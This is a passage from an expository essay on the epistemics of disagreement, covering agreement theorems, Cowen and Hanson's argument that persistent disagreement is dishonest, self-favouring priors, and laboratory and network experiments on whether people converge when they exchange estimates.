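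This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins' theorem, which concerns predictions of future data. Ruth and Paul come to agree that about 70% of future tests will be alarming, but they disagree about what that frequency indicates. Real investigators face the same problem when evidence is suspiciously plentiful. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be damning, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest a fault in the measurements.

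The theorem is that for every model in which people are certain how to interpret the evidence, some arbitrarily small doubts will produce lasting disagreement. In a standard family of cases, though, agreement survives small doubts if their tails shrink exponentially or faster, as those of a bell curve do. It fails if they shrink only polynomially, as in distributions where extreme values are fairly common.

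Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the doubts are small enough, people's beliefs stay close for a long time before they diverge. In the example, Paul would at first attribute the gap between 70% and 72% to bad luck, and for thousands of tests he and Ruth would both be nearly sure that the systems are dangerous. By my calculation, he would need about 20,000 tests to change his mind.

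## 2001 to 2004: the argument that persistent disagreement is dishonest

Two people with different priors can disagree forever, and scholars still dispute whether rational people can have different priors. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, set that question aside and asked an easier one: do people who disagree meet the standards of rationality that they apply to everyone else? They tentatively concluded that most don't. (They had circulated a first version in 2001.)

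Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because the people involved systematically break standards of rationality that they profess and hold others to. This is closer to hypocrisy than to lying, since someone can believe everything she says and still disagree dishonestly in this sense. Cowen and Hanson think it unlikely that people are lying about their opinions. People sometimes accuse their opponents of insincerity but rarely admit to it themselves, and it is hard to see how so many could be wrong about whether they are lying.

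Their argument has six steps.

1. In a typical lasting disagreement about facts, each side knows the other's opinion and sees itself as honestly trying to believe what is true.
2. Honest truth-seekers who share a prior don't knowingly go on disagreeing, even if they have different evidence, slight doubts about each other or limited powers of calculation.
3. So typical disagreements come from different priors, or from people who aren't really seeking the truth.
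4. The difference in priors that best explains them is that each person's prior favours that person's own reasoning.
5. When people criticise others, they condemn opinions that rest on such self-favouring priors.
6. People who disagree in the typical way therefore break a standard that they apply to others, which makes their disagreements dishonest.

Only the second step assumes a common prior, and that step also rules out private information as an explanation for persistent disagreement. Someone who thinks rational people may have any priors can still accept the conclusion that such disagreement is dishonest, provided they also criticize others for being conceited.

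Hanson had long been interested in which disputes fit the opening description. In a mailing list post titled "Opinions as Evidence", Hanson (1997) asked readers for cases in which two communities knew each other's views, held their own views sincerely and stably, and agreed that the issue was one of fact. He excluded cases in which one side was a small group that reasoned much worse than most people. Such disputes are easy to find, but they may not be typical of human opinion. In a later blog post, *We Agree On So Much*, Hanson pointed out that on most topics people agree either that they know the answer or that they hardly know anything, and that they disagree on the narrow range of topics where they have a little information, roughly one bit.

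### John, Mary and the speeding car

Cowen and Hanson explain the second step with a story. John and Mary hear a noise, look out of different windows and see the same car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. They tell each other what they think, revise their opinions, and keep exchanging them.

If Mary thinks that John is honest and would believe what she believes if he had her information, his different opinion is a sign that he noticed something she didn't. She has no good reason to give her own glimpse extra weight just because it was hers. Suppose John's glimpse suggests the car is six years old and Mary's suggests three. If both glimpses are equally good, both should say four and a half. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is short-sighted, she can reasonably give her glimpse twice the weight of his, but then he should too,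 and both should say four.

If John and Mary disagree about whose eyes are better, Cowen and Hanson argue that they should treat this as another question of fact and pool what they know, such as who wears glasses. Cowen and Hanson treat differences in reasoning the same way. A person's opinion depends partly on their mood, their style of analysis and whatever they happened to be thinking about. Mary doesn't know that her state of mind was more reliable than John's, so she should want to average over both. If he has evidence that his was better, she should want to hear it.

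Evidence about competence is therefore like any other evidence, and people should learn from others' low opinions of their competence. If John thinks Mary is a poor judge of cars and she respects him, learning this should make her less sure of herself. If each still thinks the other is the poor judge, they have a second lasting disagreement, which needs explaining as much as the first.

This reply doesn't cover every case. If Mary really is a poor judge, she may also be poor at recognising it. John would then be right to stick to his view, and only Mary would be at fault. Cowen and Hanson answer that John and Mary can have many biases and still agree, as long as each has a "rational core" that corrects for them. They compare this core to a chief executive who treats reports from many irrational employees as mere data and corrects for their mistakes before issuing a statement. But John may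 doubt that Mary has such a core, or that it is in charge.

Cowen and Hanson also rely on Monderer and Samet's result that slight doubt allows only slight disagreement. But Lederman's countermodels show that large doubts can keep even good reasoners with a common prior disagreeing widely. The second step therefore rules out private information about the car more convincingly than it rules out justified distrust.

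### Why nobody can predict the other's next opinion

In *Disagreement is unpredictable*, Hanson (2002) found that if two ideal reasoners share a prior, neither can publicly predict whether the other's next opinion will be above or below their own last one. This result applies at any point in a conversation, whereas agreement theorems usually describe the end, when opinions have stopped changing.

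Suppose John has said "six years" and Mary, having taken this into account, has said "three".

1. Let M be the set of states compatible with everything they have said so far. M consists of whole groups of Mary's, and in each group her estimate is three. By the adding-up step in Aumann's proof, the average age of the car over M, weighted by the prior, is three.
2. Once John has heard her, M also consists of whole groups of his. In each group, his new estimate is the car's average age there, so his new estimates also average three over M.
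3. Someone who knows only what John and Mary have said aloud should therefore expect John's next estimate to be three.

John may say two or five, but what they have said so far gives no reason to expect his estimate to be above Mary's rather than below it. Their successive estimates follow a random walk, so the best public forecast of the next estimate is the latest one.

Mary can have a *private* expectation about which way John will differ. Suppose both give a claim a 50% chance, and then Mary looks it up and finds that it is false. She is now at 0% and expects John, who hasn't heard, to still be at 50%. But she can't truthfully tell him that he will be above her, because he would work out what she had found and drop to 0%. Hanson proved more generally that if John can count on learning whether Mary expects his later estimate to be above hers, then she never expects it to be. The proof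 again averages over M, where Mary's forecasts of John's estimate have the same average as her own estimates. So if it is common knowledge that no forecast is lower than the matching estimate, none can be higher.

This result holds even when new private evidence keeps a Bayesian dialogue from ever settling down. If John looks at a photograph of the car between Mary's statement and his own, the public forecast of his next estimate is still three.

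In real conversations, however, when John has said six and Mary has said three, Mary can usually predict correctly that his next answer will be more than three. Cowen and Hanson conclude that if John behaves like this, he is making poor use of the information in her estimate. They cite a laboratory experiment by Hanson and William Nelson as further evidence that people are predictable in this way.

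The result matters for unshareable evidence because it applies even when nobody discloses anything. Suppose Paul and Ruth have a common prior and trust each other's reasoning. If everyone can foresee that Paul's next estimate will again be far below Ruth's last one, her secret evidence can't explain their disagreement. When people's priors differ, their disagreement is easy to predict and doesn't imply a mistake. For example, if John is known to start from the view that most cars on his street are old, he will predictably give a higher answer than Mary.

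### Reasoners with limited computing power

Nobody can do the calculations that the theorems require, so perhaps private information can sustain disagreement between people with ordinary brains. Hanson argued that it can't. Hanson (1997) announced the first draft to the same mailing list, with the title "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information". The published version is Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*

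A "Bayesian wannabe" would like to be an ideal reasoner but lacks the computing power. Such a person's estimate equals the estimate an ideal reasoner would make from the same information, plus an error. The error can be of any size and can vary from state to state. The version of the theorem in Hanson (1998), in *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, his doctoral thesis, has these conditions, put here in terms of Ruth and Paul:

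- They share a prior.
- They nearly agree that Ruth's estimate is higher than Paul's by at least a certain amount.
- Each believes that their own errors average out to about zero, since otherwise they would correct for them.
- Paul keeps his estimates consistent with a simple inequality that connects the size of their disagreement with their average errors.
- Paul believes that when either of them thinks they have such a disagreement, that person is usually right.
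- They both understand what follows from these conditions, and nearly agree that the conditions hold.

By the theorem, they must also disagree about Ruth's average error. The proof is short if neither of them is ever wrong about whether they disagree. Over all the states in which Ruth's credence is at least 36 points above Paul's and both know it, the credences they would have had as ideal reasoners have the same average, for the reason Aumann gave. The whole gap must therefore come from their errors, so Ruth's average error must be at least 36 points higher than Paul's. Paul thinks his own average error is zero, so he must think Ruth's is at least 36 points, while she thinks hers is zero.

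If they can be wrong about whether they disagree, the second disagreement may be smaller than the first. When the other conditions are met exactly, Hanson's formula gives a minimum of about 24 points for the second disagreement if each is right about whether they disagree 95% of the time. It gives no minimum if they are right less than about 85% of the time.

Private information doesn't affect this second disagreement. Ruth's average error is an average over many possible states, so learning more about the true state can't change it. Hanson compares this to two people who value a gold coin using different approximations of π. If the coin is a disc with a radius of 10 units and a thickness of 0.1, and gold costs $100 per cubic unit, someone who uses 3.14 gets $3,140 and someone who uses 22/7 gets about $3,143. Each may know exactly how the other calculated the value, and learning more about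 the coin wouldn't help them agree.

Average error in this sense, though, is an average across everything that might have happened, and nobody could calculate it for a real person. In ordinary life, Paul would judge Ruth's errors by her record of past forecasts. In Hanson's model, that record is part of the state, so it can help Paul judge how wrong she is likely to be this time, but not her average error. People who disagree about that average may just be making different rough guesses. Their disagreement would then be about computation, as Hanson says, but to show that it is dishonest, Cowen and Hanson need to explain why each side prefers its own guess.

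### Self-favouring priors

Cowen and Hanson argue that people can't be born with a separate prior for every dispute, because they can have detailed opinions on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA. But a single inborn tendency could affect every dispute. They propose that priors differ because each person starts with a prior belief, held without evidence, that he reasons better than others.

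People also form different first opinions by chance, because of their mood or how they first heard the question put, and each then trusts their own opinion more. Suppose John and Mary have equally good eyes, but each gives their own glimpse twice the weight of the other's. John then says five years and Mary says four. Each knows exactly what the other's glimpse suggested, so they have nothing left to exchange. Mary could also have told John in advance that his estimate would end up higher than hers. Real people disagree in this predictable way, but reasoners with a common prior don't.

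John may know that self-flattery is universal. He knows that if he had been Mary, he would have thought that Mary reasons better. So he and Mary agree about what each person would think in each position. They still don't have a common prior, because they give different probabilities to the claim that John reasons better than Mary.

Cowen and Hanson's main objection to such priors is that they violate "indexical independence". An indexical fact is one that a person can state only with a word like "I", such as "I am John". Such a fact should make no difference to a prediction of whether John is right once someone has enough ordinary facts, such as John's IQ, education and experience with cars. John's prior breaks this rule because it makes John the better reasoner on the supposition that he is John, and Mary the better reasoner on the supposition that he is Mary, even though each person's abilities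 are the same in both cases. Cowen and Hanson allow for odd cases in which indexical facts are informative. For example, someone with amnesia who still knows that he is clever can use this to work out who he is. But they think such cases are no guide to what a prior should be.

People may have special access to their own reasoning, but this doesn't justify favoring their own opinions. John knows that he thought about the car for an hour, while he has no idea how hard Mary thought. He can state this without the word "I", as "John thought about it for an hour", and if it is a good reason to trust him, it should persuade Mary as well. Mary has to rely on her own judgement to assess John's opinion, but that doesn't require her to rank her judgement above his.

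The laws of probability don't forbid a self-favouring prior. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses Wei Dai's example of a robot that knows random noise affected its prior but has no motive to correct for it. In his work on pre-priors, Hanson tried to show that a rational agent would correct for such influences. The charge of dishonesty doesn't depend on whether he succeeded, because it requires only that people condemn self-favouring priors in others.

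### The standards people apply to others

Few people have an opinion about which priors are rational, so Cowen and Hanson infer people's standards from their complaints. People object when a school administrator favours his own son for an award, when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or when a manager trusts his own judgement on an engineering question over that of better-qualified subordinates. Almost half of the sociologists in one survey expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field, and 94% of university professors in another thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Critics usually accept that such people are sincere, but complain that they believe flattering things without sufficient reason.

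This is the weakest step in the argument. The critics may hold a laxer standard than the one Cowen and Hanson attribute to them. Half of all sociologists can't be among the top ten, so people can laugh at that survey and still believe that a little extra trust in oneself is reasonable when the evidence is unclear. The judge's case is also weak evidence, because people want judges to step aside from such cases even if they would have decided fairly. Cowen and Hanson offer no direct evidence of how people would react to a mild self-favouring prior if someone explained it to them.

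Under this argument, people can still disagree without being dishonest if they are willing to defend self-favouring priors and to stop criticising others for beliefs that result from them. These conditions are more demanding than they may seem. If Ruth accepted them, she could no longer complain that Paul dismisses her 40% because he thinks too highly of his own judgement.

Another argument for the conclusion would rely on consistency. People complain when someone's statements over a single afternoon don't fit together, which suggests that they expect a person's earlier and later selves to share a prior. If they expect this because the earlier self directly causes the later one, they should expect the same of parents and children, and so of all descendants of a common ancestor. Cowen and Hanson note that most people don't go this far. A reader commenting on Econlib (2015) did, arguing that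 everyone starts with the same prior because nobody knows anything at conception. But two people who start out equally ignorant can still be disposed to react differently to the same evidence, and that is enough for their priors to differ.

### Self-deception and its uses

People are usually embarrassed to be caught in a contradiction, and clever people contradict themselves less often. Disagreement doesn't seem to embarrass people in the same way, and clever people don't seem to disagree less. Cowen and Hanson explain the difference partly by how easy each fault is to deny. A contradiction is hard to deny once someone has pointed it out, but a person accused of overrating himself can always blame the other side. If Mary asks John why he thinks so well of himself, he will mention a project that went well rather than his prior.

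Self-confidence also has benefits. A salesman sells more if he believes in his product, and even more if he thinks he does so because of its features rather than because it is his. Parents who believe in their children take better care of them. Self-deception helps people get these benefits by keeping them from noticing their bias and judging it by the standard it violates.

Self-favouring beliefs can also benefit other people. Scientists who are too optimistic about their own projects may work harder and advance knowledge faster, and a field in which everyone immediately adopted the average opinion might abandon good ideas too early. Cowen and Hanson accept that such beliefs can be useful, but they distinguish what is useful from what is most likely to be true. A scientist can still work on an idea that she thinks has a 10% chance of being right, and say so. If she reports 60% to stay motivated,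 she will mislead colleagues who take the figure as her best estimate.

Many academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest, destroy their identity or risk paralysing self-doubt. Cowen and Hanson put particular weight on colleagues who accept that disagreement is irrational but still disagree, even with one another, and infer that most people fundamentally accept not being truth-seekers. This inference goes beyond the evidence, because each of these academics may sincerely think that the others have failed to apply the theory properly.

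Cowen and Hanson then estimate how many people could be free of this fault. They call a person "meta-rational" if she honestly seeks the truth, forms opinions as if she understood the theory of disagreement, and meets the standards of rationality that most people apply to others. Suppose a fraction f of N people are meta-rational, and each person has C long conversations with randomly chosen others. Then about f²CN/2 pairs should discover each other and stop having dishonest disagreements. With two million academics, a thousand conversations each and one meta-rational person in ten thousand, that makes ten pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from cult-like or fan-like relationships, and conclude that meta-rational people are either extremely rare or unable to recognise one another. The calculation suggests that they aren't common, since one in a hundred would produce 100,000 pairs,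 but ten pairs among two million academics could easily go unnoticed.

Someone who wants to be meta-rational can't justify continuing to disagree just by being cleverer or better informed than an opponent, because a truth-seeking opponent would already have allowed for both. Ruth's secret evidence explains why she started higher than Paul, but to stay at 40% after hearing him repeat 4%, she also has to believe that he is more likely than she is to be deceiving himself. Cowen and Hanson admit that they have no general recipe for judging this, but they list some commonly suggested signs of self-deception, including emotional arousal, a personal interest in the answer and an inability to give supporting arguments. If a confidentiality agreement stops Ruth from giving her arguments, she will show the last of these signs whether or not she is deceiving herself. Paul can still look for another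 sign on their list, an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, because a confidentiality agreement wouldn't stop Ruth from considering his.

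## Experiments since 1990: do people converge when they exchange estimates?

Cowen and Hanson relied mainly on everyday observation for their claim that people give one another's opinions too little weight. In everyday disputes, an observer rarely knows what each side has seen, what priors they started from or what the right answer is. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls all of this. In a typical design, a computer picks one of several urns with stated probabilities, each participant privately sees a ball from it, and everyone estimates how likely each urn is to be the one picked. Participants then see some information about the others' estimates and estimate again. They are paid for accuracy.

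Stating the chances gives everyone the same prior about the urns, so different priors about the urns can't explain why two people still disagree after exchanging estimates. Either they are making mistakes with the evidence, or they doubt that the others have used theirs properly. They may still have different priors about one another's competence, so these experiments don't rule out self-favouring priors. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, add a practical reason for the design. To study people with different priors, experimenters would have to deceive them or choose them for beliefs they had formed elsewhere.

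People can reach agreement through bad reasoning, and the estimate they agree on can still be closer to the truth than the one good reasoning would give. Suppose a claim has a prior of 50%, and independent evidence has taken Ruth to 80% and Paul to 60%. If both move to 70%, they agree. But both had evidence in favour of the claim, so Bayes' rule gives 86%, and Ruth should have raised her estimate. If the claim then turns out to be false, 70% was nearer the truth than 86%. Because luck affects any single outcome, experimenters often measure accuracy against the full-information posterior, the probability someone would give after seeing everybody's private evidence.

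In McKelvey and Page's 1990 experiment, participants with private evidence stated their estimates, saw a public statistic that summarised everyone's, and revised over several rounds. Their estimates moved in the direction the theory predicts, but participants pooled only part of their information. This may be because they stated estimates that reflected their own evidence badly, or because they failed to work out what the public statistic implied. Later experiments separate these possibilities better.

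### Can people foresee each other's answers?

A group that fails to pool all its information may just have run out of rounds. Hanson's result, that disagreements between ideal reasoners with a common prior are unpredictable, avoids this problem because it doesn't require the exchange to have ended. Hanson and William Nelson tested it in the laboratory in 2004, and Cowen and Hanson cite the outcome as evidence that real disagreements are predictable.

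Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, studied the related question of how people expect someone else to react to new evidence. Participants who had the same prior as the other person didn't expect the evidence to shift that person's belief systematically in either direction. When the priors differed, participants expected the evidence to move the other person's belief towards the participant's own prior.

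Both expectations are sound. Suppose Ruth's prior is 40% and Paul's is 4%, and they are about to see a safety test that comes out alarming 60% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 10% of the time if it isn't. An alarming result would take Paul to 20%, and a reassuring one would take him to about 2%. Ruth gives an alarming result a 30% chance, so she expects Paul's estimate to average about 7%. Paul gives it a 12% chance, so he expects his estimate to average 4%, where it started. Neither is therefore conceited in expecting the evidence to move the other person toward their own view. If the test were infallible, Ruth should expect Paul's estimate to average 40%. The participants did less well on this point, because their predictions varied too little with the quality of the evidence.

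### Learning from other people's bets

People might understand how others respond to evidence and still fail to learn from what others do. Andreoni and Mylovanov designed an experiment in which participants had to learn from each other's actions. The participants were 48 undergraduates in groups of six. At the start of each set of bets, the experimenters picked one of four urns at random. Each urn had two compartments, and in each compartment three of the four balls were the same colour.

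| Urn | Red and green compartment | Black and white compartment | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mostly green | mostly white | 1 |
| B | mostly red | mostly black | 1 |
| C | mostly green | mostly black | 2 |
| D | mostly red | mostly white | 2 |

The participants bet on whether the urn belonged to group 1 or group 2, and knowing about only one compartment didn't help. Each participant privately saw one ball from the red and green compartment, and then they all watched 14 public draws together. In half of the sets, all 14 draws came from the black and white compartment.

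Suppose Ruth's private ball is green and Paul's is red. Both should at first give group 1 a probability of 50%. If the public draws then make it nearly certain that the other compartment is mostly white, the urn is almost certainly A or D, which takes Ruth to about 75% for group 1 and Paul to about 25%. They share a prior and have seen the same 14 draws, yet those draws have moved their estimates apart. The participants behaved much as this predicts. Disagreement became more frequent as black and white balls accumulated, and less frequent in the other half of the sets, where the public draws came from both compartments.

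After every draw, participants could buy up to nine bets on each group. The first bet on a group cost one point, the second two, and so on, and each winning bet paid 10 points. Someone who gave group 1 a probability of 65% would expect to gain from a sixth bet but not a seventh, so the number of bets shows roughly what a person believed. One randomly chosen round in each set counted for money, and participants earned $20.52 on average for about an hour.

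In the crucial test, after the last draw, everyone saw how many bets the group had placed on each side so far and then bet once more. In theory, people could infer the information they were missing from these totals. If four people had seen a green ball and two a red one, and the other compartment was certainly mostly white, all six should have given group 1 a probability of 90%.

They still disagreed in 9 of the 24 sets. Of the 144 final choices, 16 went against the side with more bets. Practice didn't help, as these choices rose from two in the first sets to five in the second and nine in the third. The side with more bets was right in 21 of the 24 sets.

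In a statistical analysis of the final round, each of a participant's own earlier bets had 2.6 times as much influence on their last bet as each bet placed by someone else. If all six people had bet equally heavily, the other five together would have had about two thirds of the influence, when they should have had five sixths.

Participants varied widely around that average. In the first round, before any black or white ball had appeared, nobody had a reason to favour either group, but about 20% of participants did, and they didn't improve in later sets. They gave their own earlier bets more than ten times the weight they gave other people's. The remaining participants gave their own bets about 50% more weight, a difference that could have been due to chance. So the people who handled their own evidence worst were also the least willing to learn from others. Cowen and Hanson's argument has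 trouble with this case, in which someone judges poorly and is also bad at noticing it.

### Distrust or difficulty?

Andreoni and Mylovanov interpret the discount as doubt about other people's reasoning. Suppose Ruth and Paul are both rational, but it is common knowledge that each thinks the other is equally likely to be rational or to bet at random. When Ruth sees that Paul favours group 2, her estimate falls from 75% to 64%. Paul's rises from 25% to 36%, so they move closer without agreeing. If each were sure the other bet at random, neither would move. This illustrates Lederman's point that people can share a prior and still disagree because they aren't sure of each other's reasoning.

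In the sets with public draws from both compartments, the draws supplied the information needed to settle the question, and disagreement faded. Participants could evidently use evidence they saw directly, but they had trouble when the same kind of evidence reached them through other people's choices.

Either distrust or the difficulty of the task could explain this pattern, since working out what a total of several hundred bets implies about six hidden balls is harder than counting balls. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. Some distrust was also justified, because a fifth of the participants were betting strangely. But the totals were right often enough that it is reasonable to call the scepticism excessive among people who almost ignored them.

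The result is consistent with Aumann's theorem, because nobody saw the others' final bets and so the final beliefs were not common knowledge. The participants failed at the inference that should have made those beliefs agree, though another round might have narrowed the gap further.

### When exchange brings agreement but little accuracy

Linardi (2010), in *Information and Motivation In Organizations*, observed pairs over more rounds, using almost exactly the exchange that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described. Thirty participants at the California Institute of Technology played 22 games each, with a new random partner for every game. The computer chose a box with known probabilities and showed each player one black or white ball from it. The first player stated a probability for each box, the second saw this and answered, and they alternated until they had made five statements. Participants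 were paid up to 25 cents for each answer under a scoring rule, and earned between $19 and $22.

Ideal players would have needed very little time, because in all four versions of the game a player who saw a black ball would arrive at a different probability from one who saw a white ball. The first statement therefore shows which colour the speaker saw.

Participants' actual statements were much less informative. When participants saw the same colour of ball in the same version of the game again, they gave a different opening answer 81% of the time. A partner who hears such an answer can't be sure which colour prompted it, and if the partner's reply is just as erratic, it adds more noise.

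In terms of a choice between two boxes, the pairs' opening statements were about 25 percentage points apart on average. The players' first revisions narrowed the gap by 10 points and their second by only 2, so about half of it remained, whereas updating by Bayes' rule would have closed it completely.

The relevant benchmark for accuracy is someone who ignored both players and kept the prior. The figures below are average distances from the full-information posterior in the two versions with two boxes, converted from Linardi's measure into percentage points.

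| Version | Prior | First statement | Last statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative balls | 40 | 24 | 19 |
| Less informative balls | 12 | 18 | 14 |

In both versions, talking made the players' answers more accurate. But with the less informative balls, an outsider would have done slightly better by ignoring the conversation. The versions with three boxes showed the same pattern. The published article, *Accounting for noise in the microfoundations of information aggregation* (Linardi, 2017), therefore concludes that exchanged estimates are not always closer to the full-information answer than the prior is.

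The prior can be hard to beat when the two balls differ in colour. In the version with less informative balls, one box had a prior of 33%, and 30% of its balls were black, compared with 60% in the other box. One black and one white ball nearly cancel out, giving a full-information posterior of 30%. Only answers between 27% and 33% beat the prior, which is a narrow range for people estimating in their heads. But participants also did badly with the more informative balls, where the range was wider. There, the prior was 40% and the full-information posterior for a mixed pair was 49%, so any answer between 40% and 59% would have been an improvement. Linardi found that, in every version, at most 20% of statements beat the prior when the balls differed, but at least 60% did when they matched. With matching balls, players could beat the prior without listening to anyone, because their own ball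 was enough to move their estimate in the right direction.

Linardi's explanation is random error. Linardi's model assumes that players update correctly but make noisy statements. With the amount of noise estimated from their opening answers alone, the model reproduced the average errors at every later step quite closely. It also correctly predicted that conversation would help more in the easier three-box version than in the harder two-box version. In the model, players learn less from each other because every new statement adds new errors, not because anyone is stubborn or conceited.

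### Averaging and inference in networks

Noise is one reason people fall short of Bayes' rule, but they may also be following a different rule. In DeGroot's model, people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions without considering where those opinions came from. In a small group, this can look much like Bayesian learning. The difference becomes visible when information travels through several people, because someone who averages opinions may count the same evidence twice. If Ruth tells two friends what she has seen and both pass it on to Paul, he hears two opinions based on one piece of evidence.

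Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, compared averaging with Bayesian inference in experiments with 665 villagers in India in 2011 and 350 university students in Mexico City in 2017. They placed participants in networks of seven, chosen so that the two rules would lead to different guesses. Each participant received a private signal about a question with two possible answers and made a guess. In later rounds, participants saw only their neighbours' previous guesses and guessed again. Participants could give only an answer, not a probability, so averaging here means adopting whichever answer most neighbours gave.

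Such a rule can trap a group in an error. Suppose three people are linked to one another, and each has one outside contact. All three guess "yes", and all their outside contacts guess "no". Each of the three sees two neighbours who say "yes" and one who says "no", so none of them ever changes, even if everyone else in the network has the right answer. Chandrasekhar and colleagues use the term "clan" for a set of people with more links to one another than to outsiders. An ideal reasoner in a network of ideal reasoners would eventually treat the outsider's persistent "no" as a sign of evidence from further away in the network.

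The table gives the percentage of relevant occasions on which participants behaved in ways that Bayesian inference would rule out.

| Behaviour | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Staying with a wrong guess on which the clan had agreed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Not copying a neighbour who could see everyone they could see | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Reacting to neighbours' new guesses after already learning which answer most of the first signals supported | 94.5% | 60.0% |
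| Reacting to a neighbour who could see nobody they couldn't see | 93.1% | 61.4% |

Staying with the clan and not copying a neighbour are mistakes only if everyone reasons well and knows that the others do. A sensible villager who thinks her neighbours are just following the majority has less reason to copy one of them. An ideal reasoner would avoid the other two kinds of behaviour even in a network that included averagers, so those are harder to excuse.

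Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated what share of people inferred like Bayesians, in a model where the rest followed the majority. Their best estimates were 10% in India and 50% in Mexico. These estimates are imprecise. The Mexican figure has a standard error of 18 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. The comparison also doesn't show that schooling made the difference, because the two samples differed in many other ways. The Indian villagers' behaviour fits averaging much better than Bayesian inference, while the Mexican students seem to have been a mixture of the two types.

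People in such a network are also unlikely to reason in a fully Bayesian way. Chandrasekhar and colleagues considered a more realistic model, in which people allow for one another's mistakes, and estimated that a calculation that took four and a half hours for three people would take over 377 million years for seven. Averaging can be a sensible shortcut for people who can't do that calculation.

Earlier experiments, which Chandrasekhar and colleagues summarise, fit this pattern. Choi and colleagues found in 2005 that behaviour in networks of three people was consistent with Bayesian inference. Corazzini and colleagues (2012) asked people in networks of four to estimate the average of the first signals, let them pass on any number they liked, and found that their answers counted some signals twice. So more precise messages don't prevent double counting, but they can still help people learn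 the truth. In the theory for very large networks, averagers who pass on exact opinions eventually learn it, while those who pass on only "yes" or "no" can fail to.

Brocas and Carrillo (2025) ran a laboratory experiment in which people received noisy information and shared it only locally. Groups reached the correct consensus less often when the network was larger, local connections were fewer and signals were distributed unevenly. When groups failed, small clusters of people held on to wrong beliefs. Undergraduates did better than high-school students, which Brocas and Carrillo attribute to undergraduates being more willing to explore and to accept that their choice might be wrong.

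Averaging can also fail when two people never disagreed. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, people don't recognise that two weak signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. The error can be much larger than in Dietrich's group whose members all say 70%. If an event has a prior of 1%, independent evidence might take Ruth and Paul to 17% each. Averaging would leave them there, while Bayes' rule would take both to 80%, and the gap between their estimates would not reveal the error.

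### Changing minds in online discussion

Most disagreements outside the laboratory involve arguments, not just estimates. Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 posts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster awards a badge, called a delta, to a reply that changed their view. The researchers used a language model to sort the replies into ten argumentative strategies, then examined which strategies were associated with deltas.

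Conceding a point or offering a compromise was the strongest positive predictor (coefficient +0.86), followed by building empathy and rapport (+0.39). The coefficient was slightly negative for logical reasoning and evidence (−0.16) and more negative for challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37). Citing sources or claiming expertise made no clear difference.

These correlations don't establish that evidence puts people off. Commenters may bring out statistics when a poster is already resisting, and concede points when the two sides are already close. The posters were also unusual in having volunteered to have their views challenged. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat a reply purely as information, since conceding a point to someone gives them no new reason to abandon their position. The concession may, however, be evidence about the commenter. Someone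 who admits a weakness in her own case looks more like an honest reasoner, and ideal reasoners too would learn more from someone they trusted.

The forum can only show whether people change their views. There is no known prior, no full-information posterior to compare those views with, and usually no agreed answer, so a delta may mark a change for the better or for the worse.

### Why people stay apart

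The laboratory results count against the idea that private information alone explains lasting disagreement. Participants' first estimates differed because they began with different evidence. But in the experiments with bets and boxes, gaps remained later even though ideal reasoners could have inferred what they needed from the others' answers. Different priors about the task can't explain those gaps either. There is direct support for three other explanations: people overweight their own information, make random errors, and use shortcuts such as following the majority.

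The best summary figure for the overweighting comes from Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis of experiments in which people choose after seeing what others chose. Participants gave their own information about twice the weight they gave to other people's when the two should have counted equally. Andreoni and Mylovanov compare their own result with the meta-analysis. Between two people, this weighting would mean two thirds for one's own estimate and one third for the other person's. Ruth would move from 40% to 28% on hearing Paul's estimate, and Paul would move from 4% to 16% on hearing hers.

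A discount of this size can't sustain disagreement by itself if people keep applying it. Each round would cut the gap to a third, from 36 points to 12, then 4, then just over 1. Linardi's pairs instead closed much of the gap in their first revisions and very little in their second. They may have felt that they had already allowed for their partner's view and learned nothing from hearing it again. That is reasonable if the partner has only repeated the same number, but not if the partner has also learned something or has shown confidence by refusing to move.

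Minson (2011) suggests that the pairs of people with the most to gain from each other's estimates are the most likely to dismiss them. Averaging helps more when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the right answer. If the answer is 100 and the estimates are 80 and 120, the average is exactly right. If they are 110 and 130, the average is 120, and its error of 20 equals the average error of the two estimates. Estimates that are further apart are more likely to have the answer between them, but people are also more inclined to attribute a large disagreement to the other person's bias or error.

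None of the urn experiments tests self-deception as Cowen and Hanson describe it, because few participants would have had a reputation or career that depended on which urn a computer chose. Disagreement persisted even without such motives, so persistent disagreement elsewhere does not by itself show that people are deceiving themselves. The private evidence was also unusually easy to reason about. Participants knew which colours of ball the others could have seen and how likely each colour was, whereas Paul doesn't know what Ruth's secret could be or how likely each possibility is.

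## 2005 to 2026: what agreement costs in messages and computation

Participants in the urn experiments had only a few hidden balls to reason about. People who argue about artificial intelligence draw on thousands of facts, so Ruth and Paul may still disagree only because they don't have enough time to reach agreement. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson considered whether the conversation might need too many messages, or each message might take too long to interpret. He at first suspected that one of these problems explains why honest, rational people disagree, but he ended up rejecting both explanations. His result about messages is convincing, but his result about computation is much less so.

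### Close enough, most of the time

If Ruth and Paul each know n yes-or-no facts, reaching exactly the same credence can take 2n bits, as many as they would need to tell each other all of those facts. Aaronson therefore uses a weaker standard, under which two people (ε, δ)-agree if their credences differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. That probability comes from their common prior. If ε and δ are both 0.1, then before learning their facts, they would have expected at least a 90% chance of ending up within 10 percentage points of each other.

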